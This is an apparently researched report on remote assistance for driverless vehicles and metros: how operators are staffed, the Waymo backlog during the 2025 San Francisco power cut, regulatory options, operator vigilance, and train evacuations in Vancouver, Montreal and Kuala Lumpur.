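Theoretical estimates are far higher. In a 2020 study, Goodall calculated that the United States would need 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, if every vehicle drove itself. With about 12 million vehicles on the road at any moment, that is roughly 600 vehicles per operator. The calculation assumes that each vehicle needs help once every 397 hours and that each case takes five minutes.

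The 397 hours came from how often Waymo's test cars in California "disengaged", or stopped driving themselves, in 2018. That rate is a poor guide to how often a driverless taxi sends a request, because some requests are only precautions. With a request every two hours, as in the invented fleet, the same method would give a far higher staffing estimate, even if each request took only a minute.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied a different arrangement. When a vehicle requests help, its software simulates several ways the next moments could unfold and sends each one to a different person, so every request creates a batch of tasks. Daw and colleagues calculated the chance that a batch would exceed the centre's capacity, and concluded that remote support was already substantially more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car.

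When tasks arrive in batches, however, a low average load does not prevent waiting. If a single request creates 20 tasks and only 12 agents are on duty, eight tasks have to wait even if the centre was idle a moment before.

### When every car needs help at once

Erlang C applies when requests are independent, meaning that one car needing help does not change the chance that another will. A power cut, a flood or a large crowd breaks this condition because it affects many cars in the same way. The same problem arises on metros, where a loss of traction power can stop every train on a section and lead passengers on all of them to call the control centre.

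If each of the 1,000 cars in the earlier example sends one request within ten minutes, the 12 agents fall behind. Together they answer 12 requests a minute, so after ten minutes they have answered 120 and 880 cars are still in the queue. Clearing the queue takes another 73 minutes, and the average wait rises from three seconds to about 37 minutes.

Even that estimate is optimistic, because it leaves out all other requests. If the usual 8.3 requests a minute kept arriving, the agents would have time for fewer than four cars a minute from the backlog, and clearing it would take about four hours. In practice it would take somewhat less, since waiting cars send fewer new requests.

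The efficiency of large centres becomes a disadvantage when many cars need help at once. If all 10,000 cars of the larger fleet sent a request within ten minutes, its 95 agents would need another 95 minutes to clear the queue, compared with 73 for the smaller fleet. A company that staffs for ordinary demand as it grows will recover more slowly from a mass event.

Goodall makes the same point about a whole city by considering what would happen if the authorities stopped all automated vehicles in Boston during an emergency, for instance by marking roads as closed on digital maps. About 147,000 vehicles are moving there at any moment. Even if all 19,072 of the country's remote operators were on duty and helped only Boston, each would have almost eight vehicles to help. If each vehicle took five minutes, the last ones would wait about 35 minutes.

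To answer all the requests from the 1,000 cars as they arrived, the centre would need about 100 agents rather than 12, and most of them would have nothing to do on other days. Engineers could instead change the software so that nine in ten cars could manage without help. The 12 agents could then keep up with the remaining 100 requests.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but the software sometimes sends a request for an agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer.

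Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement published soon afterwards, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. It adds that the company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment, when the service was very small. According to the state regulator, the CPUC, driverless passenger services in California averaged under 10,000 miles per three-month period before December 2022 and exceeded two million in the three months to May 2024.

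The fullest accounts are two filings to the regulator. One is by Waymo (2026). The other, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), speaks for the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments. Together they give this sequence:

- **12:00:** The first traffic lights go dark. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them for several hours.
- **14:20:** Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic. They have to move it to make room for other crews.
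- **15:00:** Waymo starts returning some cars to their depots because its own buildings have lost power.
- **17:00:** Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level, and answers slow down.
- **17:14:** An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way. It arrives 40 minutes late.
- **17:55:** Waymo suspends its taxi service and speeds up the return of its cars.
- **18:00 to 20:00:** The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day.

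Cars returning to a depot after the service was suspended still had to cross dark junctions, so the streets did not clear immediately. Compared with six incidents on the previous Saturday, the city identified 42 between 14:00 and midnight, a quarter of which involved several driverless cars. In seven of the 42, a stationary Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of these vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes.

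The city's emergency dispatchers also had trouble reaching the company. They called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times between about 15:00 and 20:00, spending 2 hours and 36 minutes on the calls. One call lasted 53 minutes. If the total includes that call, the other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes, which is still a long time when a car is blocking a fire engine.

### Where the figures differ

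Much of the public argument has used figures that confuse cars with stops. The regulator counts a "stoppage event" when a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help, so one car can have several. Waymo reported 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 such stops, or almost two per car. SFCTA reported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on driverless vehicles, put the number of stalled robotaxis in the thousands.

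The meaning of the 53-minute figure also changed in news coverage. The city's filing says the dispatcher spent most of the 53-minute call on hold, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* report the whole 53 minutes as time on hold.

| Measure | Waymo | San Francisco agencies | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593, by up to 829 cars | SFCTA: over 1,500 robotaxis stalled | 1,593 stops, not cars |
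| Stops that ended with someone retrieving the car | Under 4% | SFMTA: up to 64. SFCTA: at least 63 | About 63 |
| Cars moved by emergency crews | Two that it knows of | SFMTA: at least four incidents. SFCTA: at least two cars | At least four |
| Longest call to the hotline | No figure | SFMTA: 53 minutes, mostly on hold | Somewhat under 53 minutes on hold |

The city's count of the cars that emergency crews moved is probably better than Waymo's, because it comes from the crews' own records. The city believes even this count is too low, since its staff had more urgent things to do than write reports.

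Waymo also points out that some of the 1,593 stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic or another vehicle in the way, so the total overstates the effect of dark traffic lights. It is also a poor measure of the backlog, because a two-minute stop and an hour-long stop each count once.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had refused to give the number at a hearing on 9 January 2026, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later it released the total, but not how long each stop lasted or where it happened. Without the durations, nobody outside Waymo and the regulator can calculate how long the cars waited for an answer.

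### Was it a shortage of staff?

Waymo has not published how many agents were on duty that evening. If there were 70, as in February, and all of them could help cars in San Francisco, at one minute per request they could have answered one request from each of the 829 cars in 12 minutes. The trouble lasted for hours, so either at least one of these assumptions is wrong or the cars sent many requests each.

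Many cars probably made repeated requests, since they crossed an average of more than eight dark signals each and each crossing could produce a new request. Agents were also serving other cities, and some may not have been certified to handle these requests. The company has not explained why the surge began at about 17:00, five hours after the first lights failed. The sun set at about that time, which may have made unlit junctions harder for the software to interpret.

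The safety engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is a fair description of the backlog, since Waymo had chosen both the confirmation rule and the number of people available to answer. But the rule was also part of the software, and the surge might have been harmless if Waymo had revised the rule as the fleet grew.

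The backlog also cannot explain everything. The car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before requests surged. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers had already spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response until the mayor texted the company.

According to SFCTA, Waymo said that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. A company can prevent this by reserving staff for emergency callers, though cars would then wait slightly longer on normal days. Waymo says it has since trained more hotline staff and begun to rank problems by urgency.

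Waymo's other changes are to its software. The company now receives an internal alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and it can mark a region as having a power cut. Cars with this information no longer need to contact an agent at dark lights, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

This is a sensible remedy, given how many agents it would take to absorb a surge. But the original rule was meant to have a person check the software's judgement at those junctions, and now nobody does. The remedy also covers only power cuts. On 4 July 2026, stalled Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the city's holiday celebrations, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In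 November, the company paused its service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

### A fixed ratio or a response time?

To prevent such backlogs, a regulator can require a minimum number of staff per vehicle or a maximum response time. The two rules protect against different failures, and California's bill SB 1246 proposes both. It would require at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles.

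A **fixed ratio** guarantees that staff are in place before anything goes wrong. At one agent per three cars, the invented fleet would have 333 agents, who could answer one request from every car in about three minutes. But on a normal day, each would have only about a minute and a half of work an hour. The rule also requires just as many agents when a company's software needs less help, and it does not ensure that they are well trained or free to answer.

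Under a response-time target, if requests for help become more frequent or take longer to handle, the company has to add staff, improve the software or withdraw some cars. It can choose the cheapest option, and the regulator does not have to guess how many people the technology needs this year.

A company can meet a target based on averages despite a disastrous failure. Suppose the centre with 12 agents must answer 95% of requests within 30 seconds, measured over a year. It receives about 4.4 million requests a year and answers about 97% of them within that limit. If one power cut then makes 1,000 requests late and leaves the company's cars blocking the city for over an hour, the annual result falls by only about 0.02 percentage points and stays well above the target.

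A regulator could apply the target to each ten-minute period instead of each year, or set a separate requirement for mass events. For example, a company might have to show that it could answer requests from half its fleet within five minutes. If each request took one minute, a company with 1,000 cars would need 100 agents, or fewer if it could prove that its software would send fewer requests. San Francisco has similarly asked for emergency plans that match the size of each fleet and that companies test in exercises with the city.

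The ambulance crew needed someone to move the car, so a prompt answer on the hotline would have helped only if the person who answered could arrange that. A useful target would therefore measure the time until the vehicle is out of the way.

A company can also reduce the number of cars when its staff are overloaded. Zoox says in its letter that it monitors its remote staff's workload in real time and, if necessary, will make fewer taxis available, call in more staff or transfer work to another centre. Reducing the number of cars works best early, while they can still leave the streets without much help. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests began to surge.

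## Can people stay ready when they rarely have to act?

Planners who calculate how many staff a fleet needs assume that whoever is on duty can deal with any problem that arises. That assumption is weakest for rare events. A metro controller may spend months correcting small delays and then have to direct an evacuation from a tunnel within minutes.

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation can make it harder for people to take over when a machine fails. The paper is about industrial plants and aircraft, but its reasoning applies wherever people supervise machines in this way.

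### Bainbridge's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Designers automate the work they can specify fully, which tends to be the easy and routine part.
2. The rest stays with people, who must also watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.
3. They usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than routine work.
4. People keep their skills and knowledge by using them, and routine work used to provide that practice.
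5. Automation therefore makes the remaining work harder while removing the practice people need for it.

The better the automation works, the less practice people get. Suppose five controllers take turns at one post, and the line has two evacuations a year at random times. Each controller would handle one every two and a half years on average, and about 14% would handle none in five years. If better equipment halved the number of evacuations, passengers would be safer, but the share of controllers who handle none in five years would rise to 37%. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

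The argument is weaker where nobody needs to take over quickly. Bainbridge accepted that a process should shut itself down if that is simple and cheap, and that failures lasting only seconds need an automatic response. Metros mostly work this way. The equipment can stop a train without help, and no controller could have reacted to the eight-second run in Yokohama. Controllers seldom need a driver's reflexes, but they need to know how to look after passengers and restore service once a train has stopped.

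### Four different problems

People can be unready for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

**Falling vigilance** means that people get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them. Citing laboratory studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to detect these events, but then somebody must notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

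*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* found that people watching for hazards while a car drove itself got worse at it over time, much as in the older laboratory tasks. The participants also found the watching demanding and stressful, so a job with little to do is not necessarily restful.

**Overtrust** means relying on a machine more than its performance justifies. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions and missed some. The system was equally reliable throughout for some participants, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes.

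After about 20 minutes, people with the consistent system were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed malfunctions very well, so tired eyes cannot fully explain the misses. People who were busy with other work seem to have stopped checking a machine that behaved consistently. Controllers also have other work, such as answering calls and making announcements, although malfunctions are much rarer on a metro than in a short experiment.

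**Loss of skill** affects both what people can do and what they remember. Bainbridge describes how an experienced plant operator brings a process smoothly to a new level, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. A controller might forget, for instance, which trains will stop if staff cut power to one section of track.

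Even a highly skilled controller can be **slow to catch up with the current situation**. Good decisions require knowing what is happening now and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to respond to a sudden failure has no such time. A break can make the problem worse, because the controller comes back more alert but with outdated knowledge of the situation.

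### What rail studies have found

British signallers do similar work to metro controllers, managing many trains from a control room with varying amounts of automation. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested six signallers on a simulator of their own area of London, where each had at least five years' experience.

Each signaller worked three 30-minute sessions, one at each level of automation. Halfway through, a researcher announced that a busy platform had closed, and the signaller had to send trains around it. Signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale, and the simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable.

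| How trains got their routes | Average workload before the closure | Average workload after | Timetable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signaller set each route | 4.4 | 5.5 | 75% |
| System repeated fixed routes | 3.3 | 4.4 | 82% |
| System chose routes from the timetable | 1.8 | 3.7 | 85% |

Workload rose most steeply at the highest level of automation, where it more than doubled after the closure. But it stayed lower than at the other levels, and the trains ran best at this level. This is good evidence that automation can help during a modest disruption, at least for experienced staff.

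The experiment is weaker evidence about readiness. The researcher told the signallers about the closure, so they did not have to notice it, and a quiet period of 15 minutes is too short for much skill to fade. With the most automation, signallers spent an average of about six minutes of each 15-minute period sitting back and watching, compared with about 20 seconds when they set every route themselves. The experiment could not show how they would perform after years of working like that.

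Europe's Rail studied the move to GoA2, in which a driver remains in the cab. For the Swedish part, researchers observed crews on the Iron Ore Line, listed their tasks, and used earlier studies to predict what would change. They expected drivers to have too little to do and to suffer more boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. The researchers say these predictions still need to be checked by experts or in the field.

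The Dutch part was the simulation in which automatic trains did not fit the controllers' software and procedures. Seven drivers, 13 traffic controllers and six network controllers, who replan trains across a wider area, worked through the same delays and disruptions first with conventional trains and then with automatic ones. They rated their workload on a seven-point scale.

When trains were late, traffic controllers' average workload rating rose from 2.8 to 3.6 with automatic trains, and network controllers' rose from 2.2 to 3.3. Drivers' ratings barely changed. In the more serious disruption, the difference in workload was too small to rule out chance.

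Participants always worked with the automatic trains second, when they already knew the scenarios. That should have made the work easier, so the order cannot explain the higher workload ratings, but software faults and unfamiliar workstations might. Participants' trust in automation also fell slightly, from 3.5 to 3.2 out of 5. The simulator could not reproduce an accident, and the researchers did not analyse how well people performed, so the results show how busy controllers felt but not how well they would handle an emergency.

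### From the cab to the control room

Results for GoA2 drivers apply only partly to controllers of unattended metros. A driver watches one track for a hazard that may need a reaction within seconds, while a controller has other work between emergencies and relies on alarms for most problems. Long, unbroken watching is therefore more of a problem for drivers.

Overtrust carries over better, since both jobs involve checking a system that is nearly always right while doing other work. Skill loss also carries over, but where drivers may lose a skill they once used daily, controllers on a new automated line may never have had much practice with serious incidents. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

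Controllers in a control room probably find it harder than GoA2 drivers to regain an understanding of what is happening, because they depend on reports and cameras, while a driver can look out of the window.

Europe's Rail expects the control room's work to change relatively little between GoA2 and GoA4. That may be true of routing trains on a main line, but it fits metros less well, because metro controllers also take over much of the driver's contact with passengers. Europe's Rail also expects that staff will still sometimes have to drive trains remotely, so driving skill would remain important even at GoA4.

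### Watching a fleet or answering requests

Remote staff can watch vehicles continuously and decide which ones need help, or they can wait until a vehicle sends a request. The two jobs are easy to confuse because, as Shi and colleagues note, some classifications treat monitoring only as preparation for assisting or driving.

Earlier estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise range from two to 12, partly because researchers did not separate watching vehicles from helping them. Bogg and Birrell therefore tested watching alone in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025). Coventry University, where they work, reports that assigning five vehicles to an operator kept the service efficient without overwhelming the operator. Waymo can assign many more cars to each agent only because its agents do not watch them.

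In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), 24 people each monitored three, five, seven and nine simulated cars in separate 15-minute trials, looking for any that were stuck. They provided help 92% of the time when a car requested it and left the car alone 94% of the time when it did not.

Many of the stops were harmless, so following the car's own assessment was often correct. But if watchers mostly do what the car suggests, they are less of an independent check than they appear to be. The trials were also busy, with each car producing a situation that might need help about once every ten minutes, or nearly one a minute with nine cars. The trials therefore provide little evidence about how well people watch after several uneventful hours.

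Staff who respond to requests avoid those hours of passive monitoring. *Remote control concept for automated trains as a fallback system* (Cogan and Milius, 2023) proposes that a remote driver should step in for a broken-down train only when the system or the operator requests it, partly because long passive monitoring can harm performance. Answering requests also gives staff practice. In the earlier example of 12 agents serving 1,000 cars, each agent would answer about 40 requests an hour, though serious incidents would still be rare.

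The drawback, as with Waymo's system, is that nobody looks if the machine fails to detect its own problem. Even a justified request can get a wrong answer, as in Austin. Because every case is new to the agent, slowly working out what is happening also becomes a normal part of the job, whereas a metro controller has to do it only occasionally. A short recording of the moments before the request could help.

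A company could test whether its cars request help when they should by having staff review a random sample of trips in which the car sent no request. If reviewers examined 1,000 such trips and found five in which the car should have sent one, the company would have a rough estimate of how often its software misses a problem. The review would come too late to help the passengers on those trips, but it would reveal failures that the company could not find by examining requests alone.

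### Keeping people ready

Most remedies come from aviation or process control, and the rail trials have mainly used simulators.

One idea from aviation is to hand some automated work back to people from time to time. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) found that this improved monitoring. A preliminary study of air traffic controllers, *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon*, used brain signals to decide when to change the level of automation. Vigilance fell steadily under full automation, and the adaptive system counteracted the decline.

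A metro could let controllers regulate part of a line by hand during a quiet period. The task should involve the trains they are supervising, because unrelated work might recreate the conditions in which Parasuraman and colleagues found overtrust. Fake failures are also risky, as Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer that seemed to fail more often.

A rail simulation offers some evidence that breaks help. Rees, Wiggins and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of breaks on sustained attention*, gave 87 students two 20-minute periods of simulated train control. Students performed better after any of the five kinds of break between the periods than after no break. Since any activity that took attention away from the task helped, rotating staff between posts might also help, if they have time for a proper handover. But the students had to deal with frequent events, unlike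 staff in a quiet control room.

Simulator drills prepare staff for rare incidents more directly. Bainbridge recommended simple simulators for learning how a process behaves and realistic ones for practising fast reactions. Nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, so drills should also teach general problem-solving. Railways already use such training, and the simulator in the signallers' experiment is normally used to train recruits and refresh the skills of experienced staff.

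Evidence that the effects of practice last is harder to find. In one of Cogan and Milius's trials, 13 students drove a simulated train for about 9 km at 40 km/h after it had stopped. A later phase added training, which improved participants' understanding of the system. These trials mainly measured opinions and awareness, not whether people could still do the job months later.

General attention training looks less promising than rehearsing a particular emergency, which at least teaches the procedure, whether or not it improves attention. The Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail regulator, reports that in a simulator experiment, three hours of attention training had no statistically significant effect on locomotive engineers, although they showed signs of following rules better.

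Regular manual driving keeps physical skills in use. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. On an unattended metro, this matters most for the staff who drive failed trains. China prefers to have a person drive the first inspection train of the day, which could give these staff practice without passengers on board. But manual driving brings back the risk of driver error, and one of the trains in the 2021 Kuala Lumpur metro collision was being driven manually.

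At GoA2, operators can alternate between manual and automatic driving. Europe's Rail cites a Dutch simulator study suggesting that operators may need to limit automatic driving to set periods to keep drivers involved. It also warns that drivers who mostly drive by hand could forget how to use the automation.

Better alarms reduce the need for constant watching, but they also influence people's judgement. In Bogg and Birrell's trials, a car's border on the screen normally turned amber after it had stood still for ten seconds. Without this alert, people intervened more often, both when the car needed help and when it did not, although the researchers had expected them to miss more problems. The amber border seems to have reassured people that the car had detected the delay.

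That reassurance is useful when a car is waiting for a passenger but harmful when the car is stuck. Displays can reduce the harm by explaining why a vehicle has stopped. Over half of the unnecessary interventions involved passengers getting in or out, and participants suggested adding a camera inside the car or updates on the passengers' progress. But Coventry University also found that too many messages became distracting. Bainbridge had similarly warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse operators.

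Limits on shift length protect against fatigue, but the evidence does not establish one safe number of hours. *Comparison of controller attention decrease during different break patterns* tested air traffic controllers during real night shifts. Working five hours without a break did not reduce their attention compared with two other patterns, though the researchers could not control every other difference between shifts. This result does not justify abolishing breaks, because the controllers took a general attention test and the researchers did not measure how well they noticed rare failures at work.

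Alertness depends on workload as well as hours worked. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* describes lapses both when traffic is light and when workload suddenly rises. A metro controller could therefore be less alert in the quiet first hour of a shift than in the busy fifth. Waymo combines adaptive scheduling with real-time vigilance checks in its testing operations. A metro could similarly run drills at quiet times to find out when its controllers respond slowly, then schedule breaks and rotations accordingly.

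## What happens when a vehicle stops and cannot go on?

When something goes wrong, a driverless train usually protects its passengers by stopping. If it cannot start again, passengers may be stuck in a tunnel or on a viaduct with no employee on board, and controllers have to get them out remotely. This is one of the hardest parts of **degraded operation**, running a service after part of the normal system has failed, usually with more manual work.

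### From failure to recovery

Operators differ in the details, but the response typically goes through these stages:

1. **Diagnosis.** Controllers read the train's fault reports and check whether other trains have stopped too. One stopped train suggests a fault on board, while several suggest a failure of the power supply or the control system.
2. **Remote reset.** Controllers try to restart the failed equipment from the control room.
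3. **Reduced speed.** If the train can still move safely, it continues slowly to a station, where passengers can get off normally. The Office of Rail and Road calls this a "limp home" configuration.
4. **Cutting power.** If the train cannot move, controllers switch off the traction power and keep other trains away from any track that people will walk on.
5. **Sending staff.** Employees travel to the train, often on foot for the last part.
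6. **Evacuation.** Passengers walk to a station or another safe place, or transfer to a second train.
7. **Recovery.** Staff remove the empty train so that service can resume.

The British principles give three ways to recover a failed train. A driver can board it and use a control desk, an operator can drive it remotely from the control room, or a rescue train can move it. A rescue driver pushing the failed train cannot see past it and needs pictures from its cameras or an assistant at its front. Afterwards, the first automatic train through the section may have to run slowly enough to stop before hitting an obstacle.

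Controllers can prepare the next stage before finishing the current one. If they spend 15 minutes on remote resets before sending anyone, passengers may wait 15 minutes longer for help. The only drawback of sending staff immediately is an unnecessary journey if a reset then works.

The Office of Rail and Road expects operators to have an evacuation plan, with timings, that they can use anywhere on the line. The plan must work at least as well as having staff on the train. The regulator does not set a maximum time, but says passengers should not have to stay on a stationary train for long periods.

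The voice link to every carriage must also keep working throughout the worst incident the operator can foresee, even if traction power fails. If the plan allows two hours for an evacuation, for example, the intercom's backup power must last at least two hours. The train must be stationary and unable to move off by itself before anyone opens the emergency doors. Passengers should normally leave on the side with the least risk.

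### How long does help take to arrive?

If an operator posts staff every 4 km along a line, a train can stop up to 2 km from the nearest employee, who would need up to 24 minutes to walk there at 5 km/h. The table gives other invented but plausible times for a train with 300 passengers.

| Stage | Time needed | Time since the train stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers identify the problem, cut the power and brief staff | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
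| An employee walks 2 km to the train | 24 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Passengers climb down through one door, one every three seconds | 15 minutes | 44 minutes |
| The last passenger walks 1 km to a station at 3 km/h | 20 minutes | 64 minutes |

Posting staff every 2 km would cut the longest walk to 12 minutes, so help would arrive after 17 minutes instead of 29. But the last passenger would still take 52 minutes to reach the station, and a 40 km line would need 20 staffed posts instead of ten. Opening a second door would save another seven or eight minutes if someone could supervise it.

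An employee who can drive to a nearby access point or ride on another train may arrive much sooner. But the example has only one stopped train. If a control system fails, every train in an area may stop at once, and the nearest employee can attend to only one of them.

### Vancouver: passengers who did not wait

Vancouver's SkyTrain has run without drivers since 1986. In July 2014 it had two major failures within five days, each disrupting service for five to six hours. The transport authority, TransLink, commissioned McNeil Management Services' *independent review* (2014) of the failures.

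On 17 July at 16:38, a computer controlling trains on part of the network failed. The cause was a circuit board more than 20 years old, and the spare boards had different connectors. Staff took a board from a training simulator and got the computer working again at 19:50. Normal service resumed at 22:33.

The failure on 21 July began when an electrician working on a live power panel caused a short circuit with an uninsulated screwdriver. The control room lost its radio, telephones, public address system and most of its screens. The trains were still running, but staff assumed they had stopped. Thirteen minutes later, they reset the main switch to restore power, which briefly shut down the train control computers and stopped every train on the two lines. If staff had known the trains were moving, they could have brought them all to stations first.

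SkyTrain's computers were working again within an hour, but they no longer recognised the trains. Staff had to drive nearly 60 of them by hand to places where the system could register them, which took about four hours. An automatic restart function was available when the control system was upgraded in 1994, but the installed version did not include it.

On both days, some passengers began to leave the trains without permission after about 30 minutes. It was over 20°C outside, and the older carriages had no air conditioning. When sensors showed an open door on 17 July, controllers had to assume that people were on the track, so they cut the power to that section. This stopped the ventilation on every train there and prevented the trains from moving, which gave the remaining passengers more reason to leave. On 21 July, the door alarms had failed too, and controllers cut the power everywhere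 because they could not tell where people were walking.

The British principles also require the power to shut off if someone opens a door without permission. This protects people on the track, but one group leaving a train can strand several others. Operators therefore have a strong reason to reach passengers before they lose patience.

On 17 July, staff reached the first train after 24 minutes, but the last passengers did not get off until two hours after the failure. One reason was a rule that allowed staff to drive only one train by hand at a time, so even a train with working motors and an employee on board might have to wait. No passengers or staff were injured on either day, partly because there was a walkway beside the track and it was daylight.

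McNeil Management Services made 20 recommendations, including these:

| Recommendation | Estimated cost in Canadian dollars |
|---|---|
| Allow staff to drive several trains by hand at once | Minimal |
| Position staff so that they can reach a stopped train in about 20 minutes | 1 million a year |
| Install the automatic restart function | 5 million |
| Give critical systems backups | 5 million |
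| Light the edge of the walkway | 5 million |
| Replace the sensors that detect people and objects on the track at stations | 10 million |
| Improve announcements on trains and in stations | 15 million |
| Add signs and loudspeakers outside stations | 15 million |

The sensors are on the list because they produced about 450 alarms a month, mostly false. Even a drinks can under a passing train could trigger one. An employee had to check each alarm, and McNeil Management Services worried that staff might stop taking the alarms seriously.

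In response, TransLink committed $71 million over five years, according to the Cloverdale Reporter's *SkyTrain shutdowns review spawns $71 million in planned upgrades*. The two cheapest measures in the table would have most directly shortened the wait on the trains. The 20-minute target would not ensure that every passenger is reached in time on every stretch of track, but it is well chosen because it falls before people started to leave.

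### Montreal: a working intercom was not enough

Passengers on Montreal's driverless light metro, the Réseau express métropolitain (REM), had a similar experience exactly 12 years after the first Vancouver failure. 华侨网's *輕鐵列車中途斷電 驚慌乘客被迫撤離* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, states that a train lost power roughly 500 metres from Île-des-Sœurs station at about 16:00 on 17 July 2026, and that passengers were stuck for almost an hour and a half.

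Most of the details come from one passenger, Sylvester, who said the carriage became stifling within ten minutes. Sylvester used the emergency button to ask for air conditioning, but a controller refused and said another train was on its way. When a different passenger called later, control room staff told people to be patient and stop calling because staff had work to do. Sylvester and another passenger then forced a door open to let in air.

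CTV News' *Montreal REM train loses power mid route forcing evacuations on track* reports that passengers had to climb up into a second train. Sylvester said that nobody gave instructions or helped, and that some people fell. Two trains behind the first also had to stop.

An employee could have walked the 500 metres from the station in six minutes, so distance alone cannot explain the long wait. The operator did not yet know why the first train had failed, and it may have had good reasons to send a second train rather than lead passengers along the track. The intercom worked, but passengers did not get the information or help they needed. The British regulator expects a plan as effective as having staff on board, and if Sylvester's account is accurate, the evacuation fell well short of that.

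Waiting is more dangerous when someone is ill. Ouellette-Vézina (2023), in *Coincee dans le REM en panne*, described an earlier REM failure in which a computer problem trapped dozens of passengers between stations for more than two hours. One woman lost consciousness. First responders reached the scene eight minutes after the emergency call, but on a metro they may still have to wait for controllers to make the track safe before reaching a patient.

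Robichaud (2026), in *REM*, reported on 17 November that the REM was breaking down less often as winter approached. Ten days later, Phénix and Bonaque (2026), in *REM*, reported that passengers had to evacuate at night after trains failed on the Champlain Bridge. Better equipment makes evacuations rarer, but a line still needs people who can carry them out.

### Kuala Lumpur: a train driven the wrong way

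Vancouver's limit of one manually driven train at a time kept passengers waiting, but operators have reason to be cautious about mixing manual and automatic trains. On 24 May 2021, an empty train under manual control collided with an automatic train carrying 213 passengers on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line.

In *Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes*, Mohsen (2021) reports that one of the train's two onboard control units failed at 18:26. Staff had passengers leave, and the empty train set off for the depot automatically using the other unit. That unit failed at 20:13, and the train stopped in a tunnel between KLCC and Kampung Baru stations.

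The control room sent a driver to take the empty train past Kampung Baru to a point where it could return to automatic operation. The driver instead took it the other way, towards KLCC, where controllers were using a route reservation to keep the passenger train out of the tunnel. According to Malay Mail (2021), they released the passenger train after about ten minutes without accurate confirmation that the empty train had returned to automatic control. The trains collided at 20:33.

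Early coverage, including Global News' *Over 200 injured after two trains collide in Malaysia* (2021), counted all 213 passengers as injured, 47 of them seriously. When the investigators reported in June, the transport minister said 64 had gone to hospital, six of them to intensive care. All six had left intensive care by then.

The investigators found no fault with the maintenance. They concluded that both the driver and the controllers had disregarded critical procedures. The controllers should have asked for the numbers on the track markers, and the driver should have reported them, which would have shown the train's direction. The minister said that conditions in the tunnel might have made the markers hard to identify.

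Here too, people lacked an independent check. With both onboard units out of action, the control room relied on the driver for the train's position, which the driver may not have been able to determine. Holding the passenger train until someone had confirmed that position would have delayed it by a few more minutes.

Selangor Journal's *LRT train collision* (2021) lists some of the 23 recommendations. The immediate ones included powerful torches, checklists for drivers and controllers, and a second driver on any train under manual control in a tunnel. The longer-term ones included regular retraining and better electronic tracking of trains that have lost contact. The operator had completed the five short-term measures by September, according to Bernama's *Improvement of LRT operations* (2021).

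Better tracking is probably the strongest of these measures, because it would let controllers locate a train without relying on its drivers. A second driver may catch a mistake but has to read the same tunnel markers. The checklist is cheap and suits a task that staff seldom perform. Isham Ishak, who led the investigation, told Selangor Journal that this kind of control-unit failure is rare, so everyone needs a procedure they understand.

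Vancouver's review was still right to recommend moving several trains at once, since people were leaving the stopped trains. But to do this, an operator needs to know where each train is and keep a clear section of track between them.

### Could someone drive the train remotely?

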